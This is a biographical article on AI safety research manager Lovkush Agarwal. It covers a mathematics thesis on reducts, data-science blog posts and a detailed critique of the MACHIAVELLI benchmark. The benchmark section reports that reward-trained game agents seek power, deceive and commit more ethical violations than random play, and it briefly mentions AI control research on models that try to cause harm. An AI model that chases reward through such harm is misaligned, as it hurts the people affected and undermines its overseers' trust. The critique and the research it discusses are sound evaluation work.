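# Lovkush Agarwal: from mathematics lecturer to AI safety research manager

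## Career from pure mathematics to AI safety

Lovkush Agarwal is a former mathematics lecturer and data scientist who moved into AI safety, research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In February 2026 they were a research manager in London for MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers (its "scholars") under experienced mentors. Agarwal's public work includes a doctoral thesis in mathematical logic, a critique of a benchmark for AI ethics, and essays on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk.

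The dates here come from MATS's staff profile, *Lovkush Agarwal*. Agarwal studied pure mathematics from 2008 to 2016, taking an MMath (a master's degree) and then a PhD. They lectured in mathematics from 2017 to 2020 and worked as a data scientist from 2021 to 2024. They took part in a series of AI safety programmes in 2024 and 2025, and then took the post at MATS.

Agarwal changed careers twice, leaving lecturing for data science and then moving into AI safety about four years later. According to MATS, Agarwal first heard in the mid-2010s about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. MATS links Agarwal's later move into AI safety to the recent rise of large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

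### Leaving lecturing

Agarwal started a blog to record the first change of career, from lecturing to data science. Agarwal wrote on its front page that the decision came in early 2020, but gave no reason for it. The lecturing job was at the University of Leicester, according to Agarwal's introduction to a June 2020 post about whether students leave their homework to the last minute.

That post describes a data analysis Agarwal did before changing careers. Students on Leicester's foundation year in science and engineering took weekly online tests, and the testing software logged when each student opened one. Agarwal learned the programming language R and plotted the opening times. For most of the physics tests, which were due at 10am on Monday, Sunday was the most common day to start, and a few students began each test between 3am and 9am. In one module the staff moved all the deadlines to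 a single Monday in February, and students' start times clustered in the week before it. The director of the foundation year responded to the charts by moving the weekly deadline to 10pm on Sunday.

Agarwal concluded that students respond to incentives, and that teachers should criticise the habit rather than the student's character. They also listed ways the data could mislead. For example, the charts used the time a student first opened a test, so a student who opened it on Wednesday but did the work on Sunday night appeared more punctual than they were. In the same post, Agarwal complained that higher education puts too little weight on data. This may hint at why data science appealed to them, but they did not give it as a reason for leaving.

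### Learning data science in public

The blog is mostly a record of self-teaching. By the end of May 2020, Agarwal had built two models to detect credit card fraud, with AUC scores of 0.852 and 0.872. AUC is roughly the probability that a model ranks a random fraudulent payment as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. In early June they wrote a program to play the board game Pentago by searching through possible moves, found it very slow, and described making it faster in another post. Their first neural network, written from scratch in Python, followed on 9 July. Five days later, by Agarwal's account, it classified images of handwritten digits with 94.9% accuracy. That is a decent score for a first attempt on a standard beginner's dataset, where good networks exceed 99%.

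Agarwal's four-part series on gradient descent, from September and October 2020, shows in more detail how he worked. Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly its predictions fit the data. The algorithm repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

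After seeing animations of this process in FastAI, an online course in deep learning, Agarwal made their own. They began with points scattered around a straight line, y = ax + b plus random noise, and used gradient descent to estimate a and b. The fitted line moved close to the data very quickly, then moved slowly towards its final position over many more steps. Points scattered around a parabola gave the same pattern.

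A simple example explains the creeping. Suppose the loss in one parameter is ½kθ², where k sets the steepness. Each step then multiplies θ by (1 − ηk). If one parameter has k = 100 and another has k = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 removes the first error in a single step but shrinks the second by only 1% a step, so halving it takes about 69 steps. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because once ηk passes 2 the steps overshoot by more each time. The range of values in the data affects k, which supports Agarwal's suspicion in the post that rescaling the data matters for choosing a learning rate.

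The third example was a wave, y = a sin(bx + c) + d. With a large learning rate, the fitted curve swung back and forth, and the swings slowly grew. With a smaller one, the curve settled in the wrong place. Agarwal attributed this to a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby but not the lowest overall. His reasoning was sound. Fitting a parabola is a linear problem, since x² can serve as another input alongside x, so gradient descent has only one minimum to find. That guarantee disappears when b and c are inside the sine.

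The next post replaced the formulas with a neural network. Agarwal then tried stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of data at each step, hoping the added randomness would move the model out of its local minimum. It did not help. In the final part, on 1 October, Agarwal described further experiments on the wave that they had run before realising that the learning rate was too big. The opening post had listed the importance of the learning rate as its first lesson. The findings were not new to the field, but the posts record a beginner's failed attempts as well as the eventual explanation.

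Other posts dealt with errors of inference. In September 2020 Agarwal wrote about the odds version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. This version multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the evidence is nine times likelier if the claim is true, the new odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. Agarwal found this version in an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on risks from AI. This is a small sign that Agarwal was following that community while training for another job.

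A February 2021 post covered collider bias, the false association that appears when researchers select cases based on something that two factors both influence. The "obesity paradox" is a well-known example. In American survey data discussed in Catalog of Bias' *Collider bias*, obesity was associated with a 24% higher risk of death overall, but a 21% lower risk among people with cardiovascular disease. Obesity is one cause of that disease, and some of the other causes are more dangerous. Patients who are not obese are more likely to have one of the other causes, so obesity looks protective by comparison.

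Agarwal collected squash ranking data from Wikipedia in September 2020 and proposed a better rating system a year later. *Project Overview* (2021) identified two faults in the Professional Squash Association's system. Players earned points based on the tournament and the round they reached, regardless of whom they beat, so a lucky draw could be worth more than a win over the world's best player. The points also had no clear meaning. Agarwal instead used a few decades of match results to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess.

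Elo addresses both complaints. In the standard chess version, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76, where a win counts as 1. After the match, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the maximum change is 32 points, the favourite gains about 8 for winning and the underdog about 24. Agarwal called the new ratings superior to the official ones. The case for their design is strong, but the real test of any rating is how well it predicts later matches. Agarwal's later critique of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark starts from a similar worry, that a score may not measure what its users think it measures.

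The blog also records that Agarwal prepared for employment by spending a week in December 2020 improving a presentation, with help from people at Faculty, a London AI company. The data science work that MATS lists began in 2021.

### Training programmes in AI safety

People who enter AI safety in mid-career often do so through short courses and part-time research projects. MATS names seven programmes for Agarwal, who took part in five and helped teach four, doing both in two of them.

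| Programme | What it offers | Agarwal's part |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | Short, intensive residential courses in machine learning and AI safety | Attended and assisted |
| SPAR | Part-time remote research projects under experienced mentors | Attended |
| AI Safety Camp | A three-month online programme in which teams work on chosen projects | Attended, leading a project |
| ARENA | An in-person course of several weeks in the engineering skills that AI safety research needs | Attended and assisted |
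| Algoverse | An online programme in which teams do AI research and aim to publish it | Attended |
| ARBOx | A two-week course in Oxford that draws on ARENA's material | Assisted |
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses with live group discussions | Assisted |

BlueDot Impact is probably the most common way into the field. According to its *About this blog*, it offers free online courses, runs in-person programmes and gives grants. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its introductory courses were long called AI Safety Fundamentals, and some of Agarwal's colleagues took them. MATS's *Rich Barton-Cooper* describes one who left a physics doctorate for software engineering in 2018, completed AI Safety Fundamentals in 2024 and ML4Good in 2025, and was a MATS scholar before becoming a research manager. There is evidence that Agarwal helped to teach at BlueDot, but none that they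 took a course there.

The best-documented work from these two years is a project Agarwal led at the tenth AI Safety Camp, from January to April 2025. Camp participants commit at least ten hours a week to a single team. Agarwal's six-member team investigated whether existing tools for automating research could do AI safety research.

The starting point was the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI had released in August 2024 to try to automate the whole research process. It chains together several LLM-based tools to generate an idea, change and run experimental code, and write up the results as a paper. In the call for team members, Agarwal described its output as weak graduate-level research at about $15 a paper, and proposed adapting the system to safety topics.

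The team first studied how the AI Scientist worked and then split into three groups. One tried to automate evals, which test what a model can or will do. Another worked on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The third wrote a template for experiments with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. The AI Scientist needs a template of working code for each kind of experiment before it can propose variations. The team reported no measured result, so the project is better evidence of what Agarwal wanted to learn than of whether the approach succeeded. There is no known co-authored paper from the project or from Agarwal's time in the other programmes.

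Automated research has advanced quickly. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), *Nature* published the research on the AI Scientist in March 2026, by which time one of the system's manuscripts had passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had devised training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These agents had a clear measure of success because they worked against public benchmarks. Much of safety research has no such measure, so the case for automating it is harder to settle.

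"Independent researcher" is a fair description of Agarwal during this period, more so than during the later post at MATS. On Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Agarwal identified as an "aspiring" AI safety researcher and an "aspiring" rationalist, a term for people in the community around LessWrong. The same profile gives their full name beside the username TheManxLoiner, which is also the username of the LessWrong account that posted the benchmark critique and the essays. Two people could share a username, but this one is unusual and the interests are similar, so it is fairly safe to identify the LessWrong account as Agarwal's.

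### Research manager at MATS

MATS pairs scholars with established researchers as mentors. In summer 2024 it supported about 90 scholars with 40 mentors, according to *Satvik Golechha*, MATS's profile of a former scholar. Research managers work alongside the mentors, and Agarwal's job was to give scholars technical guidance across several areas of alignment research, the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

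For some of Agarwal's colleagues, the work also includes pastoral support. MATS's *Keivan Navaie* describes mentoring and professional development as well as technical guidance, and MATS's *Henning Bartsch* includes coaching. The job therefore draws on both teaching and research skills, and Agarwal had experience of both before joining any of the safety programmes. Perusha Moodley, a member of the AI Safety Camp team whom Agarwal already knew, is also a research manager in London. MATS's *Perusha Moodley* describes a different background, with a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward) and 18 years as a software developer.

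MATS listed Agarwal as a research manager on 22 February 2026. Whether they still held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

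## Doctoral research on the symmetries of infinite structures

Agarwal's doctorate, supervised by John Truss at the University of Leeds, was in model theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies mathematical objects through the formal statements that are true of them. In *Reducts of ℵ0-Categorical Structures*, Agarwal (2016) studied how many ways each of several infinite objects could lose information. For the rational numbers in their usual order, there are exactly five ways, counting the extremes of losing nothing and losing everything.

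### Structures and their reducts

A structure is a set of elements with relations between them. For example, the rational numbers (the fractions, written Q) with the relation "less than" are a structure. A relation is definable in a structure if a finite formula is true of exactly the elements that stand in that relation. The formula can use the structure's own relations, "and", "or", "not", "for every element" and "there is an element". For example, "y lies between x and z" is definable from the order because it means x < y < z or z < y < x.

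A reduct of a structure is a less detailed version of it, with the same elements but only relations that can be defined in the original. If two structures can each define the other's relations, they hold the same information and count as one. For example, the three-way relation x < y < z holds the same information as the order, since x < y is true exactly when some z satisfies x < y < z.

Betweenness carries less information than the order, and the difference can be seen through symmetry. An automorphism is a rearrangement of the elements that leaves every relation as it was. Doubling every rational number is an automorphism of the order, but replacing every x with −x is not, because 1 is less than 2 and −1 is not less than −2. The replacement does preserve betweenness, so any formula written in terms of betweenness is true of the pair (1, 2) exactly when it is true of (−1, −2). No such formula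 can therefore define "less than". Betweenness still determines which of three numbers is in the middle, and whether the step from x to y goes the same way as the step from a to b, but not which direction is increasing.

Peter Cameron proved in 1976 that the ordered rationals have exactly five reducts. The first two are the order itself and betweenness. The third is the circular order, which comes from bending the line into a circle and keeping only the clockwise order of points. The fourth is the undirected circular order, which does not distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise. The fifth is the bare set, in which one can tell only whether two elements are equal. Mathematicians draw the reducts as a lattice, with more informative structures above less informative ones. The order is at the top, betweenness and the circular order are side by side beneath it, the undirected circular order is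 below them, and the bare set is at the bottom.

### From reducts to groups of symmetries

A structure with less information has more symmetries. The automorphisms of a reduct therefore form a group of permutations (rearrangements) that contains all the automorphisms of the original structure. Agarwal classified these groups instead of the formulas, a method that works under two conditions.

The groups have to be closed. A group is closed if it contains every permutation that, on each finite set of elements, agrees with some member of the group. Automorphism groups are always closed, because a permutation that breaks a relation does so on some finite list of elements. The permutations that move only finitely many rational numbers form a group that is not closed. On any finite set, every permutation of the rationals agrees with some member of this group, but the group does not contain x →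 −x, so it is not the automorphism group of any structure.

The original structure also has to be ℵ0-categorical. A structure of size ℵ0, the size of the set of natural numbers, is ℵ0-categorical if every structure of that size that satisfies the same formal statements is a copy of it. Equivalently, its lists of elements come in only finitely many kinds for each length, where two lists are the same kind if an automorphism takes one to the other. A formula then defines each kind. In the ordered rationals, lists of three different numbers come in six kinds, one for each possible ordering. Under the symmetries of betweenness, these merge into three kinds, one for each choice of middle number.

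The same merging happens for any closed group that contains all the automorphisms of the original structure. Each of the group's kinds of list combines finitely many of the original kinds, so joining their formulas with "or" defines the new kind. The resulting relations form a reduct. Because the group is closed, the reduct's automorphisms are exactly the permutations in the group. Two different reducts never give the same group, so a complete list of these closed groups is a complete list of the reducts.

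Agarwal gave the integers with the relation "differ by 1" as an example of a structure that is not ℵ0-categorical, since pairs of integers come in infinitely many kinds, one for each distance. Every automorphism of this structure preserves the relation "differ by an even number", but no formula defines that relation. A definition would have to list "differ by 0, or by 2, or by 4" and so on without end, and formulas must be finite.

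### The generic digraph

A digraph, or directed graph, is a set of points called vertices with arrows between some of them. Agarwal's definition allows at most one arrow between any two vertices. The generic digraph is the countable digraph in which every finite pattern of connections occurs. More exactly, for any three finite, non-overlapping sets of vertices U, V and W, some further vertex has arrows to everything in U, arrows from everything in V, and no arrows to or from W. This "extension property" determines the digraph. If one rolled a die for every pair of vertices to choose between an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow, the result would be the generic digraph with probability 1.

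In *Reducts of the Generic Digraph* (*Annals of Pure and Applied Logic*, 2016), Agarwal found all the reducts of the generic digraph. Forgetting the direction of every arrow gives the most natural one, the well-known random graph. Its extension property is that, for any finite, non-overlapping sets U and W, some vertex has an edge to everything in U and to nothing in W. Taking V to be empty in the digraph's extension property and ignoring the directions gives exactly this property, which proves that the reduct is the random graph.

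Other reducts come from operations that count as extra symmetries:

- **Reversal** turns every arrow around. The reversed digraph still has the extension property, with U and V exchanged, so it is a copy of the original.
- **Switching** turns around only the arrows at one chosen vertex.
- **Rotation** also acts at one vertex. Outgoing arrows become incoming, incoming arrows disappear, and new outgoing arrows appear where there were none.

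When three vertices x, y and z have an arrow between each pair, some number of those arrows follow the circuit from x to y to z and back to x. Switching preserves the parity of this number, meaning whether it is odd or even, because a switch turns around either none or two of the three arrows. Reversal always changes the parity because it turns around all three. If reversal and switching are both symmetries, one can tell only whether two triangles have the same parity.

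The full lattice has 11 members, nine of which form a main column. The generic digraph is at the top, followed by the reducts for reversal and switching side by side, then the reduct that allows both operations, and then the random graph. The reducts that Simon Thomas found in 1991 are below the random graph, and they allow exchanging edges and non-edges everywhere, at a single vertex, or in both ways. The bare set is at the bottom. The other two members form a side branch, one for rotation alone and one for rotation with reversal.

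Together, rotation and switching can remove every arrow from a finite part of the digraph. Let a be a vertex in that part. Switching at each vertex that receives an arrow from a makes every arrow at a point inwards. Rotating twice at a then turns those arrows outwards and creates incoming arrows where there were none. Switching at the vertices that now receive arrows from a gives every other vertex an arrow to a, and one more rotation at a removes them all. The number of arrows elsewhere has not changed, so repeating the process empties the whole finite part. This makes any two finite parts of the same size interchangeable, so a closed group that includes both operations contains every permutation.

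### How the proof works

Describing the 11 reducts is easier than proving that there are no others. Agarwal called the main idea of the proof "fundamentally unsophisticated". If a closed group is larger than one already on the list, it must contain a permutation that breaks a relation the smaller group preserves. The next step is to work out which other permutations the larger group must then contain. This is difficult because an arbitrary permutation of an infinite set can be highly irregular.

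Manuel Bodirsky and Michael Pinsker had developed a tool for this problem, which they called canonical functions. It relies on Ramsey theory, the study of unavoidable order in large systems. For example, any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Agarwal added an ordering to the digraph's vertices so that a theorem of this type would apply. The tool then replaces the irregular permutation with a function that agrees with it on a few chosen vertices and treats all similar pairs of vertices alike. For any finite set of vertices, the group contains a permutation that agrees with the new function on that set, so the function's behaviour can be used to work out what the group contains.

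Only finitely many behaviours are possible. In the simplest case there are 27, because a pair of vertices in increasing order has an arrow forwards, an arrow backwards or no arrow, and the function turns each of these into one of the three. One behaviour changes nothing, one reverses every arrow, four force the group to contain all the symmetries of the random graph, and the other 21 force it to contain every permutation. For instance, if the function makes every arrow point forwards and leaves pairs without an arrow unchanged, two finite digraphs that differ only in the direction of their arrows can both become the same digraph, so the group can turn one into the other. Fixing some vertices and repeating the analysis, which takes up most of the proof, yields switching and rotation.

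The argument also used Thomas's earlier classification, which covers everything below the random graph in the lattice. An early version of the paper, *Reducts of the Generic Digraph* (2014), relied on a classification for random tournaments as well, where a tournament is a digraph with an arrow between every two vertices. The thesis replaced that step with a uniform argument that would also work for the next family of digraphs.

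### Henson digraphs and maximal-closed groups

A Henson digraph is the analogue of the generic digraph among digraphs that contain none of a chosen set of finite tournaments. In *2^ℵ0 pairwise non-isomorphic maximal-closed subgroups of Sym(N)*, Agarwal and Kompatscher (2018) classified the reducts of all Henson digraphs. This work also forms a chapter of the thesis.

The possible reducts are those in the main column of the earlier lattice, though a given Henson digraph may lack some of them. Reversal is available only if reversing a forbidden tournament always gives another forbidden one, and the same goes for switching. Rotation is never available, because it can create a forbidden tournament from a digraph that contains none. Undoing a suitable rotation at one vertex of a smallest forbidden tournament removes some of its arrows. The result contains no forbidden tournament, so it occurs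 in the Henson digraph, and rotating it would recreate the forbidden one.

The classification answered a question from the mathematician Dugald Macpherson, who had asked whether Sym(N), the group of all permutations of the natural numbers, has 2^ℵ0 maximal-closed subgroups that remain different however one relabels the numbers. A maximal-closed subgroup is a closed group smaller than Sym(N) with no other closed group between it and Sym(N). If a structure has such a group as its symmetry group, removing any of the structure's information removes all of it.

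The number 2^ℵ0 is the number of sets of natural numbers. It is larger than ℵ0, so even an infinite numbered list could not include all these groups. It is also the largest answer possible, because Sym(N) has only 2^ℵ0 closed subgroups. Agarwal and Kompatscher's groups are "non-isomorphic", meaning that they differ in how their permutations combine, regardless of what the permutations act on. This is stronger than Macpherson required, and the proof of it uses a theorem by Matatyahu Rubin.

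The construction starts from an infinite sequence of tournaments, none of which contains another, that C. Ward Henson found in 1972. Each choice of which ones to forbid gives a different digraph, so there are already 2^ℵ0 digraphs. However, their automorphism groups are not maximal-closed, because reversal is still available and forgetting the directions of the arrows still gives the random graph. To fix this, the construction uses a tournament T in which one vertex has arrows to all the others but no vertex receives arrows from all the others. Forbidding every tournament that consists of T and one extra vertex rules out reversal and switching. It also prevents any vertex from connecting to every vertex in a copy of T, so the underlying graph is no longer the random graph. In fact, the underlying graph now determines the direction of every arrow.

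According to Agarwal and Kompatscher, nobody had previously classified the reducts of uncountably many homogeneous structures. A structure is homogeneous if any match between two of its finite parts extends to a symmetry of the whole. Thomas conjectured that every countable homogeneous structure with finitely many basic relations has only finitely many reducts, and the conjecture was still unresolved in 2018. The Henson digraphs all fit it, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated examples would be, because they are closely related and almost the same proof covers them all.

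### The other two classifications

The thesis also covers the countable vector space over F2, the number system containing only 0 and 1. One can picture the elements of this space as finite sets of natural numbers, where the sum of two sets contains the numbers that belong to exactly one of them. The vector space has four reducts: the space itself, the relation x + y = z + w, the set with only the zero element marked, and the bare set. Other mathematicians had already proved this by different methods, and Agarwal gave a new proof using a known classification of a broader class of structures.

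The last structure is the linear order Q.2, formed by replacing each rational number with two neighbouring points. Its classification is the least complete of the four, because Agarwal stated that it has finitely many reducts but did not list them. He only sketched the proof because the details were "dull, fiddly and uninteresting", but offered them in full to any reader who asked.

### Later use

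Estrada (2026) used the results on digraphs in *Transitive Extensions of Automorphism Groups of Generic Structures* to study when one can add a point to a structure so that it is indistinguishable from the others. In such a transitive extension, for each old point, some symmetry takes the new point to it, and the symmetries that fix the new point are exactly those of the original structure. For example, adding a point to the ordered rationals can close the line into a circular order.

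Under mild conditions, a transitive extension is a copy of one of the original structure's reducts, so classifying the reducts gives a short list of candidates. Estrada concluded that the 2^ℵ0 Henson digraphs whose only reducts are themselves and the bare set have no transitive extension. The generic digraph has one, and the paper briefly discusses how to construct it. Macpherson, whose question led to the Henson result, proposed the topic to Estrada.

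## Critique of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark

On LessWrong, Agarwal published a critique of MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures how much harm an AI agent does while pursuing goals in text adventure games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Agarwal had set out to reproduce MACHIAVELLI for the Research Engineer Club of a group called SAIL. After reading the paper and the code, they concluded that two choices in the method seriously undermined the published results. The post reports no new runs, so it criticises how the experiment was designed and presented but does not show that the measurements were wrong.

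### How the benchmark works

Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). The benchmark consists of 134 "choose your own adventure" games. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as 572,322 scenes, each with several paragraphs of text and a choice of actions. Playing a game once takes roughly 100 steps. Players earn points for achievements, which they unlock by reaching particular places in the story.

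Each scene also has labels for harm. According to Koby Lewis, who re-implemented the benchmark in 2026, LLMs wrote these labels, which correlated well with labels written by people. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues describe the three kinds of harm covered in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). "Power" adds up the player's physical, economic and social influence and their effect on others' well-being. "Disutility" counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off. "Violations" counts 13 types of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing, deception and broken promises. Each total is scaled so that a player choosing at random scores 100, and a player who scores 150 does 50% more harm than that.

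The paper compared three kinds of player. The first chose actions at random. The second used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward, in this case game points. For each scene s and action a, it estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward it could expect after taking that action, and it favoured actions with high estimates. The third was an LLM, GPT-4 in the original experiments. Its prompt contained the scene, the options and a list of target achievements, and it replied with the number of an action.

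Agarwal examined three of the paper's claims. The most general was that there is "some tension between maximizing reward and behaving ethically". The second was that the RL agent earned high rewards but behaved less morally than the random player, with less concern for well-being and less aversion to power. The third was that the LLM agents were Pareto improvements on the random player, meaning that they did better on points or harm without doing worse on the other.

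### The choice of 30 games

The published scores come from only 30 of the 134 games. Agarwal quotes Pan and colleagues' explanation that they had identified games "where points and harms are positively correlated", in which agents trained to maximise reward did badly on the measures of behaviour. He found no fuller explanation in the paper, and the code seemed to contain only a fixed list of the chosen games.

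Suppose a reward-trained agent's harm is measured correctly in six games, with scores of 160, 140, 120, 80, 60 and 40, where a random agent scores 100. The average is 100, so training for reward makes no overall difference to harm. A researcher who reports only the three games with scores above 100 gets an average of 140 and concludes that reward-seeking agents do 40% more harm than random ones. Reporting only the other three would give an average of 60 and the opposite conclusion.

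Agarwal therefore called the claims about a tension and about the RL agent's harmfulness "extremely misleading", and suggested that an honest version would say that the agent is less moral than a random one "when you ignore the 104 games where this is not the case". That wording goes a little too far, because Pan and colleagues said that they had identified 30 games with the pattern, which does not establish that the other 104 all lack it. Agarwal also acknowledged assuming that the researchers had run every game before choosing among them. The assumption is reasonable, since it is hard to know where trained agents behave badly without training some.

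How much the selection matters depends on the missing games. If the RL agent's average harm score were 160 on the chosen games and 100 on the other 104, its average over all 134 would be about 113, so the effect would be much smaller but would still exist. For the effect to disappear, the missing games would have to average about 83, which would mean that training for reward made agents noticeably less harmful in those games.

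Thirty examples are enough to support the claim of "some tension" if it means only that some games reward harmful behaviour. They cannot show how common the tension is, but others have used the result as if they could. For example, the survey *AI Deception* (2023) cited the benchmark as demonstrating an "empirical tendency of goal-seeking agents to learn unethical behaviors". Similarly, the claim about the RL agent holds for the chosen games but is unproven for the full collection. The selection weakens the claim about LLMs less. Where points and harm go together, it should be harder to gain points without doing more harm, so a Pareto improvement should be harder to find in these games.

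Choosing such games also makes sense, because researchers can only test a method for making agents less harmful in games where agents would otherwise cause harm. The 30 games suit that purpose, as long as nobody treats them as a representative sample.

Agarwal also objected to the name "test set". In machine learning, a test set is normally data kept out of training, but the RL agent trains on the same games that produce its score. The name makes more sense for the models that predict whether an action is harmful. Mujtaba and colleagues trained theirs on the benchmark's other games and evaluated them on test games.

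### A partial rerun

Choosing games by their results creates another risk, which Agarwal did not discuss. An agent may behave badly in a game partly by luck, and if researchers use the same runs to choose the games and report the scores, the scores will exaggerate the bad behaviour. Researchers can check for this with new training runs. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their own RL agents on ten of the 30 games and averaged ten plays per agent. They replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2 7B, a much smaller LLM. The table shows points as a percentage of those available.

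| Player | Points | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RL | 29.7 | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| RL with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| LLM | 12.8 | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |
| LLM told to behave morally | 12.4 | 99.4 | 100.6 | 97.0 |

The RL agent again earned the most points and did the most harm, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the original result. However, the results varied widely between games. The average score for killing was 162, with a standard deviation of 190. Nine games with a score of 102 and one with 702 would give the same average and about the same spread, so a few games may account for most of the extra harm. The rerun also doesn't test the other 104 games, because all ten come from the selected 30.

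Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience" gives a better idea of how strong the tension is. A separate model predicts how harmful each action is. If the prediction is above a threshold, the agent's estimate Q(s, a) falls by a penalty λ, making the agent less likely to choose that action. In the rerun, this removed about nine-tenths of the RL agent's extra violations and lowered its score by only two percentage points. Even in games chosen for their conflict between points and ethics, the agent could earn most of the points without doing most of the harm.

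The violations score may also exaggerate the difference because it is a total for the whole playthrough. An agent that keeps a game going for longer has more opportunities both to earn points and to commit violations, so it could score worse than the random player without behaving any worse in a typical scene. Reporting violations per scene alongside the total would help to distinguish worse behaviour from longer play.

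### Unequal training

Agarwal's other main objection was that the comparison between the RL agent and the LLM is unfair. The RL agent trains separately on each game, while the LLM plays without any practice or worked examples. A reader who sees them side by side in a chart would assume that they had similar preparation.

The paper gives the RL agent 50,000 training steps per game, or about 500 plays at roughly 100 steps each. Agarwal noticed that the code appears to run 16 copies of the game in parallel and to take 50,000 steps in each. He suggested that the agent may therefore take 800,000 steps and play the game about 8,000 times. Mujtaba and colleagues also report 50,000 steps per agent, but do not say whether this counts all the parallel copies together. The researchers kept the version of the agent that had scored highest during training.

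The LLM also has no memory within a game. Pan and colleagues explained that it saw only the text of the current scene because the model could take in a limited amount of text at once. This could affect its harm score as well as its points. Dorn and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a commitment at step 3 and has forgotten it by step 30. The benchmark can count a broken promise as a violation even when the player had no way of knowing about the promise. The RL agent also chooses based on the current state of the game, but its estimates reflect what it learned in hundreds or thousands of earlier plays.

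Agarwal asked whether it was surprising that an agent with this much practice "does better than a random agent or a forgetful zero-shot LLM". ("Zero-shot" means without examples.) It is not surprising, so the scores are weak evidence of whether RL agents are inherently more capable or more dangerous than LLMs. An LLM trained for points on the same games might become just as harmful.

The objection does little damage to the three claims, though, because two of them compare an agent with the random player. Measuring what training for reward does to behaviour requires comparing a trained agent with something untrained. Heavy training explains why the RL agent earns so many points, but the finding that it also does more harm is a separate result. The lack of training doesn't undermine the claim about LLMs either. If an LLM beats the random player without practice or memory, the handicap makes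 the result more impressive. That claim is still weak, because it may depend on the model. In the rerun, Llama 2 barely differed from the random player and committed slightly more violations.

### Strengths and later use

Agarwal stressed that a post about flaws gives a skewed picture of the work. They credited Pan and colleagues with building an interface that lets others test agents on all 134 games, and with proposing numerical measures of harm, work that included an overview of how academic fields understand power. They also praised the early attempts to make agents less harmful.

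Other researchers have used the benchmark in ways that avoid the problems Agarwal identified. To test software that detects bad behaviour, Dorn and colleagues used the games to produce 200 records of LLM play, half from agents instructed to act ethically and half from agents instructed to act unethically. This did not require the games to be representative, or the LLM to have been trained in the same way as an RL agent.

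A lesser complaint in Agarwal's post was that the method was hard to work out because the code was hard to read. Most functions had no written description, and the code had no type hints, which are notes stating what kind of data a function expects. Lewis made the same criticism in *A Call for Better Type Hints in AI Safety Tooling*, with MACHIAVELLI as one example.

### The 2026 version in Inspect

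Lewis rebuilt MACHIAVELLI for Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that lets evaluators run more than 200 tests through one interface. The new version uses the 30 games whose selection Agarwal criticised. In *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, Lewis argued that a benchmark of this kind should be run on every new generation of models, because new models are usually at least as capable as old ones but may be less ethical. The selection matters less for this purpose, because if every model plays the same games, a rise in harm from one model to the next is informative even if the games are unusual.

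The work confirmed that the LLM is given only the current scene. It also showed that the original code picks an action at random when a model fails to give a usable answer, a detail Lewis could not find in the paper. This pulls the model's score towards 100. If a model's own choices would earn a harm score of 60, but half of its answers are unusable, its reported score might be around 80. A model that is bad at following the answer format can therefore look ethically indifferent. This matters in practice, since Lewis found that Claude Haiku almost always began with a remark about needing to think, despite instructions to give only a number.

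Lewis tested recent Claude models and a small Qwen model. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page gives these scores from June 2026, all scaled so that the random player gets 100. Higher is better for achievements and lower is better for the rest.

| Model | Achievements | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 99.0 | 101.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
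| Qwen3 4B | 121.8 | 101.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |

None of the three models is strictly a Pareto improvement on the random player. Sonnet unlocked more achievements and committed fewer violations, but its disutility was slightly higher. Haiku did less harm on every measure but unlocked fewer achievements. Qwen's power score was slightly above 100. Some of these differences are small and could easily be noise, so the table does not refute the original claim about LLMs, but it gives it little support.

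*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which shares several authors with the MACHIAVELLI paper, had already found few major differences in score between chat models on this benchmark. More capable models tended to do somewhat worse, with correlations of about −0.5 between general ability and safety on the benchmark's three measures of harm.

Lewis ran each game only once per model, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues averaged ten plays. One play follows a single path through a branching story, and a different early choice could lead to quite different scenes. Single estimates with no confidence intervals were also typical of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026).

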